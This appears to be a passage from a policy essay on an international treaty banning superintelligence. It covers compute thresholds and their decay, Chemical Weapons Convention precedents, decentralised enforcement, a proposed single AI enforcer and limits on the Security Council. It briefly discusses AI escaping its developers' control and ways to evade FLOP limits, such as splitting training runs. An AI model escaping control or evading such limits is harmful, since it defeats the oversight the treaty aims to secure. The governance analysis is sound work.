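The draft agreement's outcome definition explains why the treaty exists, but in practice the treaty uses numerical limits to determine who has broken it. Article II also contains a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks those limits is trying to build superintelligence.

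### Defining a ban by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops a cylinder of it on a town. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion.

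India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Fundamental Provisions*, explains why the definition has two parts. The test of intent covers any chemical, even one not yet invented. The test of types and quantities is objective, which makes it harder to lie about intent. For example, a factory owner who claims that his nerve agent is for medical research would have trouble explaining why he needs ten tonnes of it.

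The Convention also has schedules, which list particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty's annex as reproduced in a Canadian parliamentary bill. An unlisted poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone makes it for that purpose.

This is the closest of the three methods to how peremptory norms work, and it would suit an enforcer's ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already has a similar formula. But the quantity test, which would make ten tonnes of nerve agent suspicious, is much weaker for something that reproduces, because a single vial of a virus may be enough for a pandemic.

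Purpose is a poor test for superintelligence. Nerve agent generally stays in its drum until someone decides to release it, so the owner's intentions are a fair guide to the danger. But people who fear superintelligence mainly fear that it will not do what its owner intends. A company that wanted to cure cancer could build a system that escapes its control, and the company's good intentions would not protect anyone else.

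The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons banned a weapon mostly before armies had used it. The protocol defines the weapon by its purpose. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but still allows range-finders and other military lasers. The draft agreement cites the protocol as a precedent for acting early, and notes that the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That gap hardly matters for lasers, but a ban on superintelligence has to prevent people from building it by accident.

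Purpose can still be useful for granting exemptions. The draft agreement lets its technical body approve work on self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the normal limits, if the body supervises that work. An applicant would have to show that the training fits the stated purpose, much as the factory owner has to explain his ten tonnes.

### Defining a ban by a measurable ingredient

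For everything else, the draft agreement counts computation. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over and over, and the total amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the result can be. The draft's main limits are:

- **more than 10^24 FLOP:** no one may carry out the training run;
- **more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model:** no one may carry this out either;
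- **between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list;
- **less than 10^22 FLOP:** anyone may train without permission;
- **more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent:** the owner must keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, or longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore supports the cap on training, since someone with a small hidden cluster would need years to exceed the training cap.

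The draft sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, which companies had already exceeded. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than that, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about three times as much. MIRI's team chose a low number partly because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and partly because better training methods could produce dangerous models with less of it. Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships that exceeded the new limits.

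They would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but chose to limit computation because inspectors can measure it in advance. A limit on computation can catch a large but harmless scientific model and miss a small but dangerous one. It also ignores some sources of capability, such as running a model for longer, which can improve its results on hard problems. Barnett thinks governments might also have to monitor how people run models if this could make permitted models dangerous. Developers might also spread one large training run across many small clusters that are each below the limit.

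### How a threshold decays

A limit on training computation becomes less effective every year as developers learn to do more with less. A training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 will probably produce a more capable model than the same run did in 2025. Physical limits on weapons do not have this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, and a kiloton is the same amount of energy now as it was then.

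If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it has been divided by *r*^*t*. A system that needs 10^25 FLOP today, ten times the draft's main limit, would need 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years of threefold annual falls, which is below that limit. With sixfold annual falls, it would need 10^25 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, after the same period.

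| Yearly fall | Needed after three years | Time until below 10^24 | Time until below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 FLOP | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last column matters most, because below 10^22 FLOP the draft asks for no permission at all.

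Nobody knows which row is right. The usual figure, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 estimate that the required computation halves every eight months. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that matched an earlier model's capability using less computation. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few data. An average would also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

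Some evidence suggests that a ban could slow the decay. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both depend on scale, so much of the apparent progress may have happened because companies kept building bigger models. If so, people limited to small training runs would benefit less than the usual rate suggests. This finding relies partly on extrapolation, so I wouldn't base a safety limit on it.

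Automation could speed up the decay. Improving algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts AI will take over relatively early. It also estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year, or nearly sixtyfold in three years.

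The cap on chips also becomes less effective over time. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. If the requirement kept falling threefold a year, sixteen would be enough after about six years, and the draft allows anyone to own a cluster of that size without monitoring. To get the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers.

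### Adding Novichok to a list

The Novichok case shows how long governments take to update a technical list when they have a strong reason to. Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and rumours about them circulated for years before someone used one in an English city. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had considered the agents in 2011 but found nothing they could verify.

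| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | A nerve agent poisons the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury |
| 30 June 2018 | A second exposure in nearby Amesbury leads to a death |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the change |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects, so the proposal goes to the full conference of member states |
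| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts this proposal and a revised Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

Most of these dates come from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the last from its *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took 27 months from the attack, even though the Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes. These were the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997, according to Chemistry World. Russia could object within 90 days of the Council's recommendation. An objection sent the proposal to the conference but could not veto it. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its additions.

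The drafters tried to cover chemicals that had not yet been made. Russia wanted narrow entries, but the joint proposal described two families so broadly that, by Kelle's account, they cover around 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, not counting some variants. Critics complained that some of these molecules were probably not very toxic and that two families might still be too few.

The critics were right that the list was incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on the list, though its structure combined features of the newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, and suggests that states reaffirm the general-purpose criterion.

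That criterion made using either poison illegal all along. The gap in the schedules only meant that states did not have to declare these chemicals or open related facilities to routine inspection. The Convention can still work when its list is out of date because a weapon's illegality does not depend on the list.

A ban on superintelligence that relied on a computing limit would have no such protection. If governments took 27 months to lower the limit, the computation needed for a dangerous system would fall by a factor of 12 at a threefold yearly rate, and by a factor of nearly 60 at a sixfold yearly rate. Governments were also able to respond after Salisbury because that disaster was survivable.

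### A stale list or a self-extending one

Suppose the drafters put a limit of 10^24 FLOP into a mandate that the enforcer cannot change. After about two years at the threefold rate, someone could legally build our 10^25-FLOP system, and the enforcer would have to let them.

Now suppose they tell the enforcer to prevent rival superintelligences and to adjust the limit as it sees fit. It might begin with the largest data centres, move on to smaller ones, and end up searching people's homes. Each step could be a good-faith response to algorithms that need less computing power. But the enforcer would be deciding for itself how much of ordinary life its short list of prohibitions covered.

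The draft agreement already restricts research that would make training more efficient, as well as computers, because a limit on computation does little good if algorithms keep improving. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors would interview researchers about their work, and the draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. MIRI's team says it dislikes this part of its plan. A ban on a technology tends to spread to whatever makes the technology easier to build, whereas banning torture doesn't require restricting research.

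The approved list of techniques is a clever way to keep the rules from becoming outdated. Any new method is banned from medium-sized training runs until the technical body approves it, so an inventor can't escape the treaty with a method its drafters didn't foresee. But peremptory norms leave people free to do whatever the norms do not forbid, whereas this rule requires them to get approval first. That might be acceptable for a small part of computing, but it would be intolerable as a general principle for an enforcer with overwhelming power.

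The night-watchman proposal offers a partial answer. Since its enforcer would keep improving and would block only *comparable* systems, it could relax its limits over time, provided it stayed far enough ahead. This answer helps much less with viruses, which stay just as deadly however capable the enforcer becomes. Someone would also have to check which systems the enforcer counts as comparable.

A better answer is to put what the enforcer must prevent in the mandate and the numbers in a technical annex, which a separate body could change by a quicker procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its schedules. In the draft agreement, a technical body proposes changes and either the United States or China can veto them.

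Delegation keeps a mandate narrow only if the delegated power is itself narrow. Lowering a number from 10^24 to 10^23 is a limited power, but the draft's emergency power also covers the boundaries of forbidden research, which is much broader. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a sensible alternative in its notes. States could use different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly technology might overtake it. The annex could also set a floor, such as the power of an ordinary home computer, that the technical body could never go below.

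Expiry dates protect against a different abuse, the emergency measure that never ends. Under both versions of the text, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. In the earlier version, approval takes a majority of a fifteen-member council. In the later one, the council begins with only the United States and China, and either can refuse. The veto would make both countries more willing to sign, but it would also let one of them end an emergency limit while the danger continued. I think the majority rule is safer. A final text should also expressly stop the official from issuing the same change again on day 31, which neither version does.

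Thirty days is short enough to keep a threshold current. Even if the required computation fell sixtyfold a year, it would fall by only about 30% in a month, and at the threefold rate by less than 10%. A council that met every month could keep up with steady progress fairly easily, so the enforcer doesn't need to set its own limits as thresholds decay. It needs a temporary power only for sudden jumps like the transformer.

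The annex could also lower the limit automatically, for example by dividing it by three every year. Nobody would have any discretion to abuse, and governments would know the rule years in advance. After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in roughly nine days. But a fixed schedule fails if the true rate of improvement is sixfold or sixtyfold a year. It would be better to measure the rate every year by training models on permitted amounts of computation and testing how much they had improved. The council would then confirm the new figure.

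None of this would catch a new kind of AI that needed very little computation, because every number in the annex would measure the wrong thing. The enforcer could use its thirty-day power to pause such a project and explain the danger, but only the governments that wrote the mandate could ban it permanently, because that would be a new prohibition.

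## Who enforces: many states or one power

When a state breaks a peremptory norm, enforcement falls to other states, which have no common police force and usually have reasons to do little. The night-watchman proposal would give the whole job to one machine. Governments have long experience with enforcement by many states, most recently against Russia. In 1946 the United States proposed something fairly close to a single enforcer for atomic energy.

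### What other states may do and must do

If one country breaks a trade agreement with another, a third country normally has no right to complain. But each state owes compliance with peremptory norms to the international community as a whole, which lawyers call an obligation erga omnes. Under Conclusion 17 of the International Law Commission's 2022 text, any state may therefore invoke the responsibility of a state that breaks a peremptory norm and demand that it stop and promise not to do it again. The state making the demand can also seek compensation, but only for the victims.

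The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ in 2019 over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Court confirmed in July 2022 that The Gambia could bring the case even though none of the victims were Gambian. The Gambia still needed Myanmar's consent to the Court's jurisdiction, which Myanmar had given by joining the Genocide Convention without a reservation like Rwanda's, which excluded that jurisdiction.

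Conclusion 19 adds duties for all states when the breach is serious, meaning gross or systematic. They must cooperate to end it "through lawful means", refuse to recognise the resulting situation as lawful, and not help to maintain it. In 2002, British judges applied the rule on recognition to aircraft that Iraq had taken from Kuwait's national airline after invading in 1990. They refused to give effect to the Iraqi decree that had handed the aircraft to Iraq's own airline. The rule has a humane exception. The ICJ explained in 1971, when South Africa was illegally occupying Namibia, that other states still had to accept Namibian records of births, deaths and marriages.

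The duty to cooperate is newer and vaguer. In 2001 the Commission doubted that the duty was yet part of customary law, but by 2022 it thought court decisions had established that it was. The Commission prefers action through the UN, though groups of states may also act together. It does not specify how much any state must do, and many of its examples are resolutions. Two of these deplored the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 as flagrant violations of international law, but no coalition followed either resolution with sanctions.

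Even an organisation with a clear right to use force may hesitate. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the government was killing opponents. Burundi's president threatened to fight them, and African leaders dropped the plan within weeks.

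### Countermeasures by uninjured states

A state can always respond to a breach with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach. They must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and end when the breach ends. An injured state may clearly take them, but lawyers disagree about whether anyone else may.

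In 2000 the Commission proposed a draft article that allowed any state to take countermeasures against serious breaches. Several governments objected that powerful states would decide for themselves who had broken the law and punish whomever they liked. The final articles of 2001 say only that they do not affect "lawful measures" by uninjured states, which leaves open whether those measures include countermeasures. The phrase "lawful means" in Conclusion 19 leaves the same question open.

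The objection is serious, since a poor country can hardly freeze the assets of a rich one. But without countermeasures, states using the right in Conclusion 17 can often do little more than complain. States have also taken such measures repeatedly, as when European governments suspended trade with Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. State practice has grown since 2001 and now supports allowing them, though most of it comes from Western states and their allies.

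### Law without a police force

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, thought that a legal system must attach sanctions to wrongs. International law met this test because a wronged state could respond with reprisals or war. But he considered it a primitive system, in which the victim acts as judge and police officer, much as families once did in blood feuds. In *Peace Through Law* (1944) he argued that states should first centralise judgment in a court they all had to obey, and that a world police force could only come later. A night watchman would reverse this order by centralising force before any court had the authority to direct it.

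In *Outcasting* (2011), the American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued that a legal system can work by denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation. They were answering the common complaint that international law isn't law because nobody enforces it. Medieval Iceland had courts but no king or police. When a court declared a man an outlaw, nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him, and anyone could kill him. The World Trade Organization uses a milder version of this. If a country loses a case and does not comply, the organisation can authorise the winner to raise tariffs against it.

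Outcasting would suit AI hardware well, because few companies can make advanced chips. The earlier draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies relies on it by letting only members own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. But outcasting takes time, and it works only if the target still needs something from those excluding it. It would do little against a state that had already stockpiled chips, and nothing against a sect that wanted to release a virus.

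### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the largest recent test of decentralised enforcement. Russia could veto Security Council action, so the General Assembly took up the matter.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022: deplores Russia's aggression and demands withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
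| 7 April 2022: suspends Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 24 February 2026: calls for a ceasefire and respect for Ukraine's territory | 107 | 12 | 51 |

The figures for 2026 come from Censor.NET's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution in support of peace in Ukraine* (2026). The texts differ, so the fall from 141 to 107 isn't an exact measure of how much support Ukraine had lost. The change in the American position is clearer, because the United States had voted for the first resolution but abstained in 2026, after trying to remove the passages on Ukraine's territorial integrity and a just peace. According to Obozrevatel's *Генассамблея ООН приняла резолюцию о поддержке длительного мира в Украине* (2026), the Assembly rejected that attempt by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions.

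Voting required little of states, and far fewer took stronger action. Roughly forty governments imposed sanctions, most of them in Europe and North America or among US allies in Asia and the Pacific. They were about a fifth of the UN's members but produced more than half of the world's output. Most states in Africa, Latin America and Asia did not impose sanctions. India bought about 2% of its imported oil from Russia before the war, and within two years it was buying more than a third from Russia at a discount.

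The strongest measure was freezing the reserves of Russia's central bank. The EU and the G7, a group of large rich democracies, froze about €300 billion of Russian assets, according to Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026). Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear held €204 billion of it in September 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026).

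The freeze shows why the dispute about countermeasures matters. Ukraine, as the injured state, could clearly take countermeasures, but other countries hold the money. Lawyers also dispute whether freezing a central bank's reserves violates its immunity. If it does, those countries need the contested right to take countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf. They can unfreeze the money later, but giving it to Ukraine would be much harder to reverse and therefore harder to defend as a countermeasure.

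Governments have so far stopped at that line. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russian assets indefinite but failed to agree on a plan to use them, mainly because Belgium's prime minister feared the legal and financial risks. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion instead. The same day, the EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*).

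Ukraine gets only the income from the frozen Russian assets. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that Euroclear has passed about €8 billion of this income to the EU for Ukraine since July 2024. That is around 4% of the Russian assets Euroclear holds.

Enforcement has also been expensive for the company that carries it out, and few companies would volunteer to do it. Sanctions and Russian retaliation caused Euroclear €233 million in direct costs in 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. Soha reports that in May a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank about $225 billion, roughly as much as the company has frozen. Euroclear rejects the claim, and income from the frozen assets can cover its costs.

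States have kept up decentralised enforcement against a nuclear power for more than four years, but it has not ended the breach or the war. A night watchman with the proposed powers would have stopped the invasion at the border.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the controls were working.

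Baruch wanted punishment to be certain for offences that included having a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so permanent members of the Security Council could not shield themselves.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the American plan needed the approval of the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and it went no further.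 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded, because Stalin was already building a bomb. His scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. He also had reason to distrust an authority that the United States and its allies would dominate. Its inspectors would travel through his country while the United States kept its weapons.

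The punishment clause in the Baruch Plan probably made agreement harder without making anyone safer. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based the plan, thought the clause was a mistake because no treaty could make it possible to punish a great power without going to war with it. His report relied on warning instead. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so if a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would be alarmed and would have plants of their own.

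A superintelligent enforcer might make Baruch's clause work, because it could stop a great power without a war. But its builders would face the same argument about which steps should come first. Until the enforcer was running, other powers would have to trust whichever government or company was ahead not to use its lead. The night-watchman proposal addresses part of this problem by letting rival powers inspect the training. Stalin could refuse the American offer because he was three years away from his own bomb. A government three years behind in a race to superintelligence might be unable to refuse, and its signature would then be weak evidence that it thought the terms were fair.

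### Protective actions

Under MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a government that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. The executive council can call for an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require the country to give up hardware.

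Article XII applies if that fails or there is no time for it. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence may take "protective actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a facility. These actions must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must follow sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards.

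These limits are sensible, but the draft makes it easier to attack a building than to inspect it. An attack needs no prior approval, while an inspection needs consensus on the council, so the United States or China can block a visit to its own laboratories. The earlier draft is better on this point, because a majority of its council could order an inspection.

Article XII could also void the whole treaty. Members arguably consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but countries outside the treaty do not. The draft justifies attacks on non-members as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a data centre that might produce superintelligence next year is far from an imminent attack. If the self-defence argument failed, two members would have agreed that they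 could commit aggression against a third country. Under Conclusions 10 and 11, that would void the limits on training and chips as well. Putting the use of force in a separate agreement could reduce the risk.

The draft cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The International Law Commission's commentary includes a less favourable precedent, Israel's bombing in June 1981 of a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The General Assembly condemned the bombing as a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression", and some historians think it pushed Iraq into a larger secret weapons programme.

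The single enforcer looks better here. A Chinese strike on an American data centre would both remove a danger and weaken a rival, and nobody in Washington would believe that China had acted only to remove the danger. A single enforcer acting as a night watchman would have no territory or industry that gained from the strike. It could probably disable the site without killing anyone, and the target could not retaliate, though that would be a drawback if the enforcer was wrong.

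### The Manhattan Trap

Perhaps neither design is necessary. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A machine that could defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of. Even if it obeyed, the few people in command of it could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

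Rational governments should therefore prefer that nobody builds it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which a state races only because it fears that the other will. Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back:

- holding back is worth 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
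- racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*
- holding back is better if 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%

On these numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Restraint could hold even with quite poor verification, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If racing alone is worth *w* points instead and the other numbers stay the same, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above 1/(11 − *w*).

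| Value of racing alone | Trust needed before holding back pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

A president whose engineers say they can control the system may well put its value at 9 or 10. In an example from Katzke and Futerman that points the same way, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one.

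The argument therefore holds only if governments are already afraid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Trust would also be harder if more countries could build a superintelligence. If ten could, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60%.

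The argument does not remove enforcement either, because the war that everyone fears is itself a sanction, of the decentralised kind Kelsen described, in which each state judges and punishes for itself. The argument does suggest that two frightened nuclear powers would rarely have to carry out the threat, which seems right. But a company that trusts its own safety team, or a terrorist, does not weigh risks as a state that wants to survive does. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that stopping non-state actors may be a separate reason for strong verification, and that control would get harder if developers could train a superintelligence on scattered computers. Heavy enforcement is needed mainly against reckless actors, who may be few.

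### The trade

A single enforcer would fix two defects of enforcement by many states. The first is free-riding, where everyone wants a rule enforced but each would prefer that others bear the burden. Belgium carried much of the legal risk of the freeze on Russian assets while other countries bought cheap Russian oil. A single enforcer would do all the work itself. The second defect is the impunity of strong states. The UN deplored the invasions of Grenada and Panama, but the United States faced no consequences. A machine that could overpower any army could apply the same rule to the United States as to any other state, provided that its mandate contained no exemption.

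An enforcer that acts alone would not have to persuade anyone else, so it would rely only on its own judgment. In February 2003 the United States presented its evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to the Security Council. Most members were not convinced enough to authorise a war, and they were right, because the weapons did not exist. Needing partners works somewhat like having independent checks on a monitor's alarms, because each government examines the evidence with its own experts and suspicions.

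Governments would also lose the chance to refuse. Turkey's parliament refused in March 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. This did not prevent the war, but it forced the Pentagon to give up its planned northern front. Such refusals make wars with doubtful justifications harder to wage. They can also protect guilty governments, as when African leaders dropped the Burundi mission, so losing them is not always bad. The loss is greater when the evidence for enforcement is a prediction about what a laboratory will do next month.

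A mixed design could keep some of the protections of having many enforcers. The enforcer could pause a suspicious project on its own but need the agreement of perhaps ten governments from different regions before it destroyed anything. States could keep control of chip exports, so that they could still use outcasting without the enforcer. Acheson's idea of spreading the plants could apply to the enforcer's data centres, which would make it harder for one government to seize them all. Each of these measures would slow enforcement, and the consent rule would bring back some free-riding and vetoes.

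Spare capacity would be the hardest thing to replace after relying on a single enforcer. By 2026 the United States was abstaining on Ukraine at the UN, yet the European freeze stayed in place because the other members of the coalition did not have to follow its largest member. If a night watchman stopped working or began to misread its mandate, other states would need the forces and skill to take over. After a few decades of leaving enforcement to the machine, there might be no states left with either.

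## Who binds the enforcer

States that had lost the forces to replace a failed enforcer would also be unable to stop one that broke its own rules. International law addresses this danger at least formally, because whoever enforces a peremptory norm is also bound by it. For example, a state may not torture prisoners to make another state stop torturing. The rule applies even to the UN Security Council, which has more legal power to enforce than any other body.

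### Orders that create no duty

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. Article 103 makes members' Charter duties prevail over their duties under other treaties. A country that has promised by treaty to supply its neighbour with oil must therefore stop if the Council orders an oil embargo against that neighbour.

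Peremptory norms limit even the Security Council's power to bind states. Under Conclusion 16 of the International Law Commission's 2022 text, a binding act of an international organisation creates no obligation "if and to the extent" that the obligation would conflict with a peremptory norm, and the commentary expressly applies this to the Council. Article 103 of the UN Charter doesn't change this, because it gives priority to obligations under the Charter, and here no obligation arises. If one paragraph of a resolution conflicts with a peremptory norm, the other paragraphs remain binding as long as they can work without it, whereas a new treaty with one conflicting clause is entirely void.

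The Commission thinks it highly unlikely that the Security Council would openly order a breach of a peremptory norm. Before a government disobeys a resolution, it should look for a reading that avoids the conflict, and then follow the same slow procedure of notice, objection and settlement that applies to treaties. In its commentary, the Commission warns against treating Conclusion 16 as "cover for unilateral repudiation" of the Council's decisions.

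### An embargo that helped one side

A more likely danger is an order that looks neutral but helps someone commit a crime. In September 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the UN Security Council banned all weapons deliveries to it at the Yugoslav government's request. Bosnia became independent the next year and war broke out there. Bosnian Serb forces could draw on the Yugoslav army's stocks, arms factories in Serbia and smuggling along the Danube, but the Bosnian government had nothing comparable.

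Bosnia sued Yugoslavia at the ICJ in 1993 and asked, among other things, for access to the means of preventing genocide, which in practice meant weapons. The Court made its interim order without ruling on the UN Security Council's arms embargo. Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, considered the embargo in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993) and argued that Article 103 of the UN Charter cannot put a Security Council resolution above jus cogens. If it could, the Council could order states to take part in genocide, which he thought nobody would accept.

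Lauterpacht thought the arms embargo had left Bosnia too weak to resist ethnic cleansing, and so had made UN members, unknowingly and unwillingly, "in some degree supporters" of genocide. He did not accuse the Council of intending this. He wrote that, in strict logic, the embargo might have stopped binding members with respect to Bosnia. They would then have been free to sell it weapons, though hardly obliged to.

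He stopped short of that conclusion because it depended on several debatable steps: that the embargo caused the imbalance in weapons, that the imbalance contributed to genocide, and that a resolution becomes void once it has such effects. He would declare only that the embargo's validity had become doubtful and that the Council should reconsider it. He thought the Court could insist that the Council obey the rules governing it, but could not replace the Council's judgement about what threatens peace with its own.

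The Council had already voted in June 1993 on lifting the embargo for Bosnia. Six members supported it and none opposed it, but nine abstained, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour. The Council did not begin to lift the embargo until November 1995, four months after the massacre at Srebrenica.

A superintelligent enforcer could make the same mistake while following its mandate perfectly. If it destroyed every weapon crossing a border into a civil war, it would favour whichever side already had arms factories. The mandate should therefore require it to review the effects of its measures and let the people harmed by them demand a review.

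### Two names on a sanctions list

Courts have tested the limit mainly in cases about individuals. A Security Council committee keeps a list of people it links to al-Qaeda, and every state must freeze their money. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001. He had not seen the evidence against him, and the UN had no court where he could contest it. The European Community had copied the list into a regulation, so he challenged the regulation in Europe.

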